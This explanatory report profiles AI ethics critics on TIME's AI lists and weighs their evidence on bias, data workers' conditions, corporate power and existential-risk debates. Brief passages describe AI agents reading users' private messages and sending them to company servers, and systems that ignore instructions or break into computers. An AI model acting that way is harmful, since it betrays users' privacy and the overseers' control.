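# The AI ethics and accountability critics on the TIME100 AI lists and their views

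## Who the critics are and how they came to be on the lists

The TIME100 AI is a list of the 100 people whom the American magazine TIME considers most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME published the first list in September 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has published one every year since, with the fourth appearing on 27 August 2026. The magazine sorts honorees into four categories: leaders, most of whom run companies; innovators, who build products or make art with AI; shapers, a mixed group of officials, campaigners and investors; and thinkers, most of whom are researchers. Some honorees built their reputations by criticizing the industry. TIME has no separate category for them, and this report uses "the critics" to mean the honorees known mainly for work on bias, labor, surveillance or corporate power in AI.

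TIME's own staff choose the names. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, editor in chief Sam Jacobs (2023) wrote that editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, assembled hundreds of nominations and cut them down to the final group. They also consulted people from the first list for the second (TIME, 2024), and asked industry leaders as well as outside experts for the third (TIME, 2025). None of these accounts gives a score or rule that an outsider could use to check the result.

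A place on the list therefore shows that TIME's journalists and the people they asked regard someone as prominent, not that the person is right or that TIME agrees. The State of AI (2026), an unsigned commentary, adds that because the method relies partly on recommendations from established figures, it measures whom the field would like to see recognized. TIME also has financial ties to the AI industry. Its owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, have invested in AI startups, as Jacobs disclosed. The chief executives of Cognizant and Qualcomm, two of the four sponsors of TIME's 2025 AI dinner, appear in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025). The State of AI raises the sponsorship of the 2026 list but reports seeing nothing to suggest that sponsors influence the choice of names.

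Two ideas recur in the critics' arguments and in the arguments against them. *Present-day harms* are injuries that AI systems, or the way they are built, already cause to identifiable people, such as a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face-recognition match or the distress of a worker who labels violent text all day. *Existential risk* is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the statement, lists among its signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All five were on TIME's first list that September, alongside the critics, who work mainly on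 present-day harms. A person can hold both concerns, but the two compete for attention and money.

TIME's newsroom is also connected to that competition. Two reporters who worked on the 2024 list had joined the magazine through a fellowship paid for mainly by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risk. The list includes Open Philanthropy's president, Cari Tuna. TIME disclosed the fellowship funding beneath the list and said it keeps its editorial independence from the funder.

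The table gives the critics by year, with the post each held at the time.

| Year | Name | Post when listed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meredith Whittaker | President, Signal | Surveillance, concentration of power |
| 2023 | Joy Buolamwini | Founder, Algorithmic Justice League | Bias in face analysis |
| 2023 | Alondra Nelson | Researcher, Institute for Advanced Study | Civil rights in AI policy |
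| 2023 | Richard Mathenge | Organizer, African Content Moderators Union | Data work |
| 2023 | Sarah Chander | Senior policy adviser, European Digital Rights | EU rules, policing and migration |
| 2023 | Timnit Gebru | Founder, Distributed AI Research Institute | Bias, corporate control of research |
| 2023 | Rumman Chowdhury | CEO and co-founder, Humane Intelligence | Algorithmic audits, red teaming |
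| 2023 | Abeba Birhane | Cognitive scientist | Content of training datasets |
| 2023 | Kate Crawford | Professor, USC Annenberg | Labor and material costs of AI |
| 2023 | Inioluwa Deborah Raji | Fellow, Mozilla Foundation | Algorithmic audits |
| 2023 | Emily M. Bender | Professor, University of Washington | Limits of language models |
| 2023 | Margaret Mitchell | Chief AI ethics scientist, Hugging Face | Bias, documentation of models |
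| 2023 | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Professor and doctoral candidate, Princeton | Exaggerated claims for AI |
| 2023 | Ziad Obermeyer | Associate professor, UC Berkeley | Bias in medical algorithms |
| 2024 | Amba Kak | Co-executive director, AI Now Institute | Concentration of power |
| 2024 | Lina Khan | Chair, US Federal Trade Commission | Competition, consumer protection |
| 2024 | Sasha Luccioni | AI and climate lead, Hugging Face | Energy use and emissions |
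| 2024 | Chinasa T. Okolo | Fellow, Brookings Institution | AI policy in Africa |
| 2024 | Mophat Okinyi | Chairperson, Content Moderators Union | Data work |
| 2024 | Kauna Malgwi | Chairperson, Nigeria chapter of the same union | Data work |
| 2025 | Karen Hao | Journalist, author of *Empire of AI* | OpenAI and corporate power |
| 2025 | Milagros Miceli | Sociologist, Weizenbaum Institute and DAIR | Data work |
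| 2025 | Paola Ricaurte Quijano | Professor, Tecnológico de Monterrey | AI and inequality in Latin America |
| 2025 | Latanya Sweeney | Professor, Harvard University | Data privacy |
| 2026 | Liz Shuler | President, AFL-CIO | Workers' say over AI |

Who belongs in this group is a matter of judgment. A looser definition would include John Honovich, whose publication IPVM investigates the video-surveillance industry (2023), or Tania Rodríguez, an environmental activist (2024).

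### The four best known

Joy Buolamwini came to the subject as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, when face-tracking software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which combines research with art and campaigning. Her title there is "artist-in-chief" because of this mix. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial face-analysis systems. Buolamwini testified to Congress on facial recognition in 2019, and the 2020 documentary *Coded Bias* brought her work to a much wider audience.

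Meredith Whittaker joined Google in 2006 and spent 13 years there. She founded its Open Research group and helped start Measurement Lab, a public project that collects data on internet performance. In 2017, she and Kate Crawford founded the AI Now Institute at New York University to study the social consequences of AI. The next year she became one of the most visible organizers among Google's staff. She campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, which Google decided not to renew. She also helped lead the November 2018 walkout, in which about 20,000 employees protested the company's handling of sexual harassment.

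In April 2019 Whittaker told colleagues that Google was demanding that she give up her AI ethics work and her role at AI Now to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating. She left that July and later advised Lina Khan at the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency. In September 2022 she became president of Signal, an encrypted messaging service run by a nonprofit foundation. Her move to Signal reflects part of her objection to the industry, which is about its structure. TIME reported that in a 2024 conversation with Jacobs, she expressed alarm that so much of AI depends on the infrastructure and decisions of a handful of large companies.

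Timnit Gebru earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford, co-founded the group Black in AI, and joined Google in 2018, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI. Her departure in December 2020 did more than any other event to make the critics a recognizable group, and she and Google still describe it differently. Gebru had written a paper on the risks of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", with Mitchell, Emily Bender and others. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google explain who had reviewed the paper and how. She wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent a sharply critical message to an internal mailing list for women and their allies.

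Google replied that it would not meet the conditions and that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. The two sides agree on much of the sequence, but Gebru says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. Gebru had offered to leave later, under certain conditions, and had not submitted a resignation with a date. Google chose the date and cited her message to the mailing list as a reason for bringing it forward. In the ordinary sense of the words, "fired" describes the ending better than "resigned", although Gebru first raised the possibility of leaving.

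The paper itself was also disputed. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that it ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and chief executive Sundar Pichai apologized that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company.

Mitchell's case is different because nobody disputes that Google dismissed her, in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Press reports at the time said she had been using a script to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. She later joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

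Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, exactly a year after she announced her exit from Google. Foundations funded it, and she intended it as a place to study AI without the industry's money or approval. AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026), a trade ranking, still lists her as its founder and executive director.

Of these critics, Rumman Chowdhury has worked most closely with technology companies. A political scientist by training, she led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture and started an algorithmic auditing company, Parity. In 2021 she moved to Twitter to direct its team on machine-learning ethics, where she ran a public contest that paid outsiders to find bias in the platform's image-cropping algorithm. Elon Musk cut the team within days of buying Twitter in October 2022. By then Chowdhury had helped found Humane Intelligence,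 a nonprofit that organizes outside testing of AI systems. In August 2023 it helped stage a large public red-teaming exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. Her method requires companies to open their systems to inspection, whereas Gebru built an institute outside the industry.

Several of the less famous critics have ties to these four. Amba Kak runs the institute that Whittaker and Crawford founded, Milagros Miceli leads the Data Workers' Inquiry at DAIR, and Deborah Raji did some of her early auditing work with Buolamwini. Others came to the lists separately. Alondra Nelson was acting head of the White House science office for much of 2022, while it prepared the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published that October. Narayanan directed Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor was a graduate student, according to Princeton University's *TIME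 magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023). The Harvard Gazette's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine's list of 100 Most Influential People* (2025) attributes Sweeney's selection to her leadership in data privacy, a subject older than the current AI boom.

### How the selection changed

By the grouping used here, critics made up 15 of the 100 people on the 2023 list. Their number fell to six, four and one on the lists that followed. Nine of the 15 were among the 25 thinkers in 2023 and none were among the 25 leaders, according to the names printed by the Daily Tribune, with one omission filled from TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023).

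The fall is weak evidence that their influence declined, because TIME has not yet named any of them twice. Ninety-one of the people on the 2024 list were new, and the nine who returned were mostly executives and leading AI scientists. Whittaker, who was on the 2023 list, was not one of the nine, although the editor's essay for 2024 calls her an honoree. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have appeared on all four lists. TIME keeps naming executives for as long as their companies matter but seems to name each critic only once, and it named many of the obvious candidates in its first year.

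The critics' backgrounds also changed, though they didn't shift steadily from academia to labor organizing. Twelve of the fifteen critics in 2023 came from research, but only two of the six in 2024 did, Luccioni and Okolo. Two others in 2024 led organizations of content moderators, whom Mathenge had also represented a year earlier. In 2025, three of the four critics were again academics. Karen Hao is the only journalist in the group. The 2026 entry, TIME's *Liz Shuler* (2026), profiles the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States.

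The State of AI describes critics with institutions behind them as new to the latest list, and the skeptics of three years earlier as researchers worrying in public. This overstates the change, since Mathenge, Chander and Whittaker all spoke for organizations in 2023, and the president of the Writers Guild of America West was on the list in 2024, although a national union federation is a much larger force than any of those. The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026) includes labor advocates among the groups on the list, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt is on it as co-founder of a coalition that seeks protections for creators. Senator Bernie Sanders is also on the list, and told TIME, "I think we have to stop the development of superintelligence." Sanders has spent his career on labor and corporate power, but someone whose main fear is extinction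 could have said the same.

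## The harms they say AI already does, and the evidence

The critics say AI already does harm in three main ways. Some systems make more mistakes about certain groups of people. Building AI takes a great deal of low-paid work, some of it traumatic. And AI adds to the power of the companies and governments that hold the most data about everyone else. Researchers have measured the errors directly. Much of what the public knows about the work comes from workers' testimony, and the claim about power rests mainly on an economic argument.

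### Bias

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well commercial software could tell women from men in photographs. This task, called gender classification, is simpler than face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Existing test sets were little help because they contained few people with darker skin. About 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, were lighter-skinned.

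The two researchers therefore built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, because a rating made from a photograph can easily be one type off. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through systems sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of people each system misclassified.

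| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3% is an average of the four group rates, weighted by the size of each group. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits, and the system got 20.8% of them wrong, which adds 4.4 percentage points to the total. Darker-skinned men add 1.5 points, lighter-skinned women 0.4 and lighter-skinned men nothing. Darker-skinned women were therefore about a fifth of the people but accounted for 70% of the errors. The average also depends on who is in the test. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, and with that dataset's mix of groups, Microsoft's overall error rate would drop to 2.2% even if the rate for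 each group stayed the same.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap by looking at South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and consistent. Microsoft's system made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This check is limited by its small sample, which included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also did not conclude that skin color alone causes the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

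The study tested gender classification software that is now nearly ten years old, while police identify suspects with face recognition. Later tests of face recognition found similar gaps. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, reported that many algorithms mistook one Black or Asian person for another 10 to 100 times as often as they confused two white people, though the gaps were small in some of the most accurate algorithms. In December 2025 the British government released the National Physical Laboratory's test of the system UK police use to search their national database. At a low threshold for declaring a match, the system returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database. The figure was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women.

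According to the Guardian, police chiefs had narrowed the gap by raising the threshold after they learned of the bias, but lowered the threshold again when forces complained of losing leads. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement in which independent testers found no statistically significant bias. But police can still use an old system, or a setting that favors leads over accuracy. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a mistaken match. Basic checks, such as asking for an alibi, would have cleared most of them, so poor police work was also partly to blame. Buolamwini adds that even accurate face recognition can be abused for surveillance.

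Tests of language models give less consistent results. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models favored women and marked down Black men, with score differences equivalent to one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the employer, to tests of this kind. Leading models then favored Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, and instructions not to discriminate did not reliably help. These gaps are mostly smaller than those in *Gender Shades*, and the group a model favors can change with the wording of the task. A company that tests a model once, on a simple prompt, may therefore learn little about how the model will treat real applicants.

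Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that bias can also come from what an algorithm is designed to predict. US hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, and it measured how ill patients were by how much was spent on their health care. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the program ranked them as healthier than they were. The team had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine. They estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.

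*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. An audit of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong, and more data on Black patients would not have helped, because costs were the wrong thing to predict. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers acknowledged that their study covered only one algorithm at one medical center. They later developed a corrected version that was both fairer and more accurate, which weakens the common claim that making an algorithm fairer must make it less accurate.

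### The work behind AI

*Data work* is paid work labeling, sorting and moderating the content that companies use to train and test AI systems. Richard Mathenge did it in Nairobi in 2021 for Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. He led a team that labeled sexual and violent text so that OpenAI's models could learn to avoid it. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, he says he did this nine hours a day, five days a week. Mophat Okinyi, who checked the team's work, reports insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. Both men also say they are proud to have made ChatGPT safer.

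Kauna Malgwi took a job at Sama in 2019, believing it was a call-center job. According to TIME's *Kauna Malgwi* (2024), she instead watched videos of rapes, suicides and wartime atrocities so that Facebook could remove them, and her decisions helped train Meta's systems to detect such content. Sama says all its staff understood the work before they started. In 2024 Malgwi told the European Parliament that she still had insomnia, and that she had probably saved lives by reporting terrorist content before attacks took place.

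Accounts of pay on the OpenAI project differ less than they seem to. Mathenge recalls earning about $1 an hour. A TIME investigation in January 2023 put the pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). A Sama spokesperson said it was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour in a Guardian article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama has also said that it pays $210 to $323 a month, which it calls more than double Kenya's minimum wage, according to Condia. That is $1.08 to $1.66 an hour for the roughly 195 hours a month Mathenge describes.

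OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, according to documents that reporters reviewed for CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*. A worker on $2 an hour received 16% of that, and the rest went to Sama's other costs and any profit.

The companies and the workers disagree most about psychological care. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered individual counseling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material and let them refuse tasks without penalty. Sama says licensed professionals were available. Mathenge says the counselor who came was unqualified and asked questions such as "What is your name?" In their 2023 petition to Kenya's parliament, quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, the former workers said they received no psychosocial support at all. Mathenge's account and the petition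 differ, but both contradict what OpenAI says it was told.

About 200 people have sued Sama and Meta over their working conditions, and one of them told CBS News that psychiatrists had confirmed their illnesses. Without a comparison group, such assessments cannot show how much of the illness the work caused, though it is plausible that watching violence all day contributed. A Kenyan court ruled in 2023 that Meta was the moderators' primary employer, and Meta appealed. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in November that the dispute was still going on. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

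Defenders of outsourcing reply that such wages are good by local standards and that many workers would have no job without the contracts. The sociologist Milagros Miceli rejects that comparison and told Dachwitz, in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, that people should instead ask why companies with billions in revenue do not pay more. Her answer does not refute the point about local wages, because a job can be better than the alternatives and still give workers a small share of what they produce. The defense is much weaker as a response to workers' trauma, since a wage above the local minimum does not make up for inadequate care.

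Miceli's Data Workers' Inquiry tries to get beyond individual testimony by making workers the researchers. She took the idea from a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by Miceli, Dinika, Gebru and other organizers, explains how it works. Between 2023 and 2025 the organizers recruited 25 data workers, from countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, and paid them €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours. Each worker or group chose a question, received training and an adviser, and interviewed colleagues. They published the results as reports, podcasts, comics or films after local lawyers had checked them.

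The 21 resulting works describe problems that an outside researcher might not have heard about. Miceli and Dinika report in *Data Workers' Inquiry* that moderators in Nairobi took dangerous drugs to cope, that a platform paid a Venezuelan worker in gift cards, and that one woman's confidentiality agreement barred her from describing her job even to her psychotherapist. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator, interviewed migrant women at Sama about sexual and economic abuse. She also learned that some former colleagues were stranded in Nairobi without pay, and a fundraiser paid for eleven of them to go home.

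The method cannot show how common these problems are because the organizers recruited only people already involved in labor organizing. They also describe the project as politically committed to fighting exploitation. One participant argued instead for free-market policies, which led the organizers to ask whether they had assumed too much about workers' views. The size of the workforce is also uncertain. TIME cites an estimate in the millions, while Miceli gives a World Bank range of 154 million to 435 million, but that range covers online gig workers of every kind.

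Karen Hao places this labor in a wider pattern in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, arguing that they exploit workers and take what belongs to others, such as artists' work and personal data. She also says they dominate the research that outsiders could use to judge them, and justify all of this as a mission to benefit humanity. Hao grants that they do not use the overt violence of the old empires.

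Some of Hao's figures for AI's use of natural resources were wrong. Her book said that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. In November 2025, the writer Andy Masley showed that this figure came from a mix-up of units and estimated that the data center would use about a fifth as much water as the town. Hao acknowledged and corrected the mistake. Masley also objected that she had presented a forecast of the water AI would withdraw as water it would consume, although power plants return most of what they withdraw. These errors undermine her case on water but don't affect her claims about labor and data, which rest on separate reporting.

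### Surveillance and corporate power

Meredith Whittaker's argument is about who can build AI at all. She told TIME that her doubts began around 2013, when someone at Google asked her to fund a system for predicting genocides and she wondered how anyone would define genocide for it. From that profile and her interview with Fritz (2024), in *Intelligence as Concentration of Power*, her argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

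1. Leading AI systems need enormous amounts of data and computing power.
2. A few companies already had both, because they had spent years collecting data about people in order to sell advertising.
3. Anyone else who wants to build AI has to rent or borrow from these companies.
4. AI opens new markets to the same companies and gives them new reasons to collect data.
5. AI therefore extends the power that surveillance gave them.

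The second premise fits Google and Meta well. It fits Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia less well, since Microsoft built its computing business mainly on software, Amazon on retail and cloud services, and Nvidia on chips. Her claim that power is concentrated has better support than her claim that it all comes from surveillance.

With cheap downloadable models available, a business that uses AI now depends less on Google or Microsoft than Whittaker's third premise suggests. Whittaker told Fritz that a single training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. In November 2026 The Record described a report in which the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models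 because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt.

Whittaker had anticipated part of this in a 2024 *Nature* article, in which she, David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West argued that releasing a model does not change who owns the chips, the cloud services and the channels to customers. She also points out that Google and Meta created the main software tools researchers use to build AI. Several of the Chinese models come from giants such as Alibaba, which has its own customer data. Downloadable models give users more choice and move some influence from the United States to China, but they do not enable a small company to train a leading model from scratch.

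Whittaker told TIME in 2023 that "the Venn diagram of privacy concerns and AI concerns is a circle." Since 2025 she has concentrated on AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps with little human input. At South by Southwest in March 2025, she described asking an agent to find a concert, book tickets and tell friends about it. The agent would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messages. Signal encrypts messages so that nobody can read them in transit between phones, but an agent with access to the phone can read them there and may send what it reads to a company's servers. She repeated the warning at Davos in January 2026.

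Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the screen so users can search them later, shows the problem on a small scale. In May 2025 Signal began blocking Recall from capturing chats. By then Microsoft had made Recall optional and encrypted the images stored on the user's computer. Developers of agents can also limit what their agents can access. But these protections depend on companies choosing to adopt them, and an agent becomes less useful with each app it cannot open.

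Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari argued separately in December 2025 that agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without error 60% of the time, and thirty steps only 21% of the time. This calculation assumes that agents never correct their mistakes, but current agents often do, and they regularly finish long software tasks. Whittaker's privacy argument does not depend on the reliability argument, because even an agent that works perfectly needs the same access.

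Governments also use AI to act on data about people. Whittaker opposed Google's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). In the gravest recent case, one strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The case is still in dispute, but press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

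Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. If the press reports are right, people acted on outdated data so quickly that they had little time to check it, which is close to what Whittaker feared from the genocide-prediction project. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the failure was due to the software and how much to the people who relied on it.

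## Their objections to existential-risk framing, and the replies

Most of the critics object to the way others talk about existential risk. They say that AI systems are much weaker than their makers claim, and that talk of extinction distracts from present-day harms, serves AI companies, and grew out of a suspect worldview. People often conflate these four objections, but few critics hold all of them. For example, Emily Bender regards "AI" as largely a marketing term, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor add a fifth objection, that even very capable AI will change society slowly.

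### Distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google, and the paper's authors objected within days. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* said that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their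 research*.

That May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that AI could surpass and destroy humanity. He told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker replied in the Fast Company article *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that biased systems can already threaten the existence of the people they harm, though not of wealthy men like Hinton. She said he had not supported Google employees when they took risks to raise concerns. She also argued that talk of runaway machines hides the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves.

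Whittaker also said there was no evidence that these models had a "spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. But Hinton's argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since a system could pursue a harmful goal skillfully without being conscious. Hinton later told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent action, but that he considers smarter-than-human AI the more serious threat. He and Whittaker therefore disagree mainly about whether that threat is real and which danger is greater.

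Joy Buolamwini makes the strongest version of the distraction argument in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023). She argues that when people rank hypothetical harms above existing ones, money and lawmakers' attention go to the hypothetical ones. She doesn't believe that AI will threaten humanity as a superintelligent agent, but she opposes putting it in weapons because it can kill without being superintelligent. She adds that companies that fear their products could end humanity should prove their concern by not releasing them.

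Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "yes/and" rather than "either/or". Yoshua Bengio's 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* similarly compared the objection to asking people not to discuss cutting carbon emissions in case it hurts efforts to adapt to climate change.

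Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts the public. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how large their impact would be. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with reading no headlines.

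| Study | What people rated | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Only the increase in Study 1 is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The one decrease, in Study 2, narrowly misses that threshold and did not recur in the larger Study 3. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care much less about bias or job losses.

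The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could raise their ratings of both kinds of risk, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Government policy offers evidence for both sides. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers discrimination in hiring systems as well as severe risks from the most powerful models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. Buolamwini had feared this kind of loss, although ministers justified the change by citing crime and national security rather than extinction.

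People who worry about extinction also have a practical reason to talk about present-day harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rose more when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Capability

Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) is about the costs of making language models ever larger. Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell warned that training uses a great deal of energy, that text from the web overrepresents some people's views, and that datasets had become too large for anyone to document. Their argument about what the models can do is shorter:

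1. A language model learns which words tend to appear together in its training text.
2. Text contains the form of language, but not what speakers intend or the things they are talking about.
3. A model that learns only from text therefore has no access to meaning.
4. When its output makes sense, readers have supplied the meaning themselves.

A "stochastic parrot" is a program that repeats likely patterns without understanding them. Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the idea in 2020 with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. They predicted the octopus would be found out when one islander, chased by a bear, asked how to defend herself with some sticks. They also showed that GPT-2, a model from 2019, was bad at simple sums. Later models handle both kinds of question easily.

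On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but nobody could have produced this proof by recombining familiar sentences.

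The second and third steps of the argument also describe today's systems less well than those of 2021. Developers now also train models on images, and reward them when their code runs or their proofs pass a check. A defender could reply that a Lean proof is pure form, so Claude may still understand nothing. Even if that is right, a lack of understanding would do little to limit what a system can do, and arguments about existential risk depend on that.

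In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, argue that "AI" is a label companies use to sell many unrelated kinds of automation. They say predictions of utopia and predictions of doom are both hype, because both assume that the technology will become enormously powerful. They advise asking what a product automates, who benefits and who is harmed. This advice is still useful when the product works well, but their treatment of great capability as hype has aged badly.

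Gebru still makes the capability objection, saying in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives describe "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. Current systems do make mistakes, but unreliability is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, because a system that can break into computers and sometimes ignores instructions is more worrying than one that does neither. The critics' evidence on bias and labor, and their claims about energy and undocumented data, do not depend on AI being weak.

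### Interest and ideology

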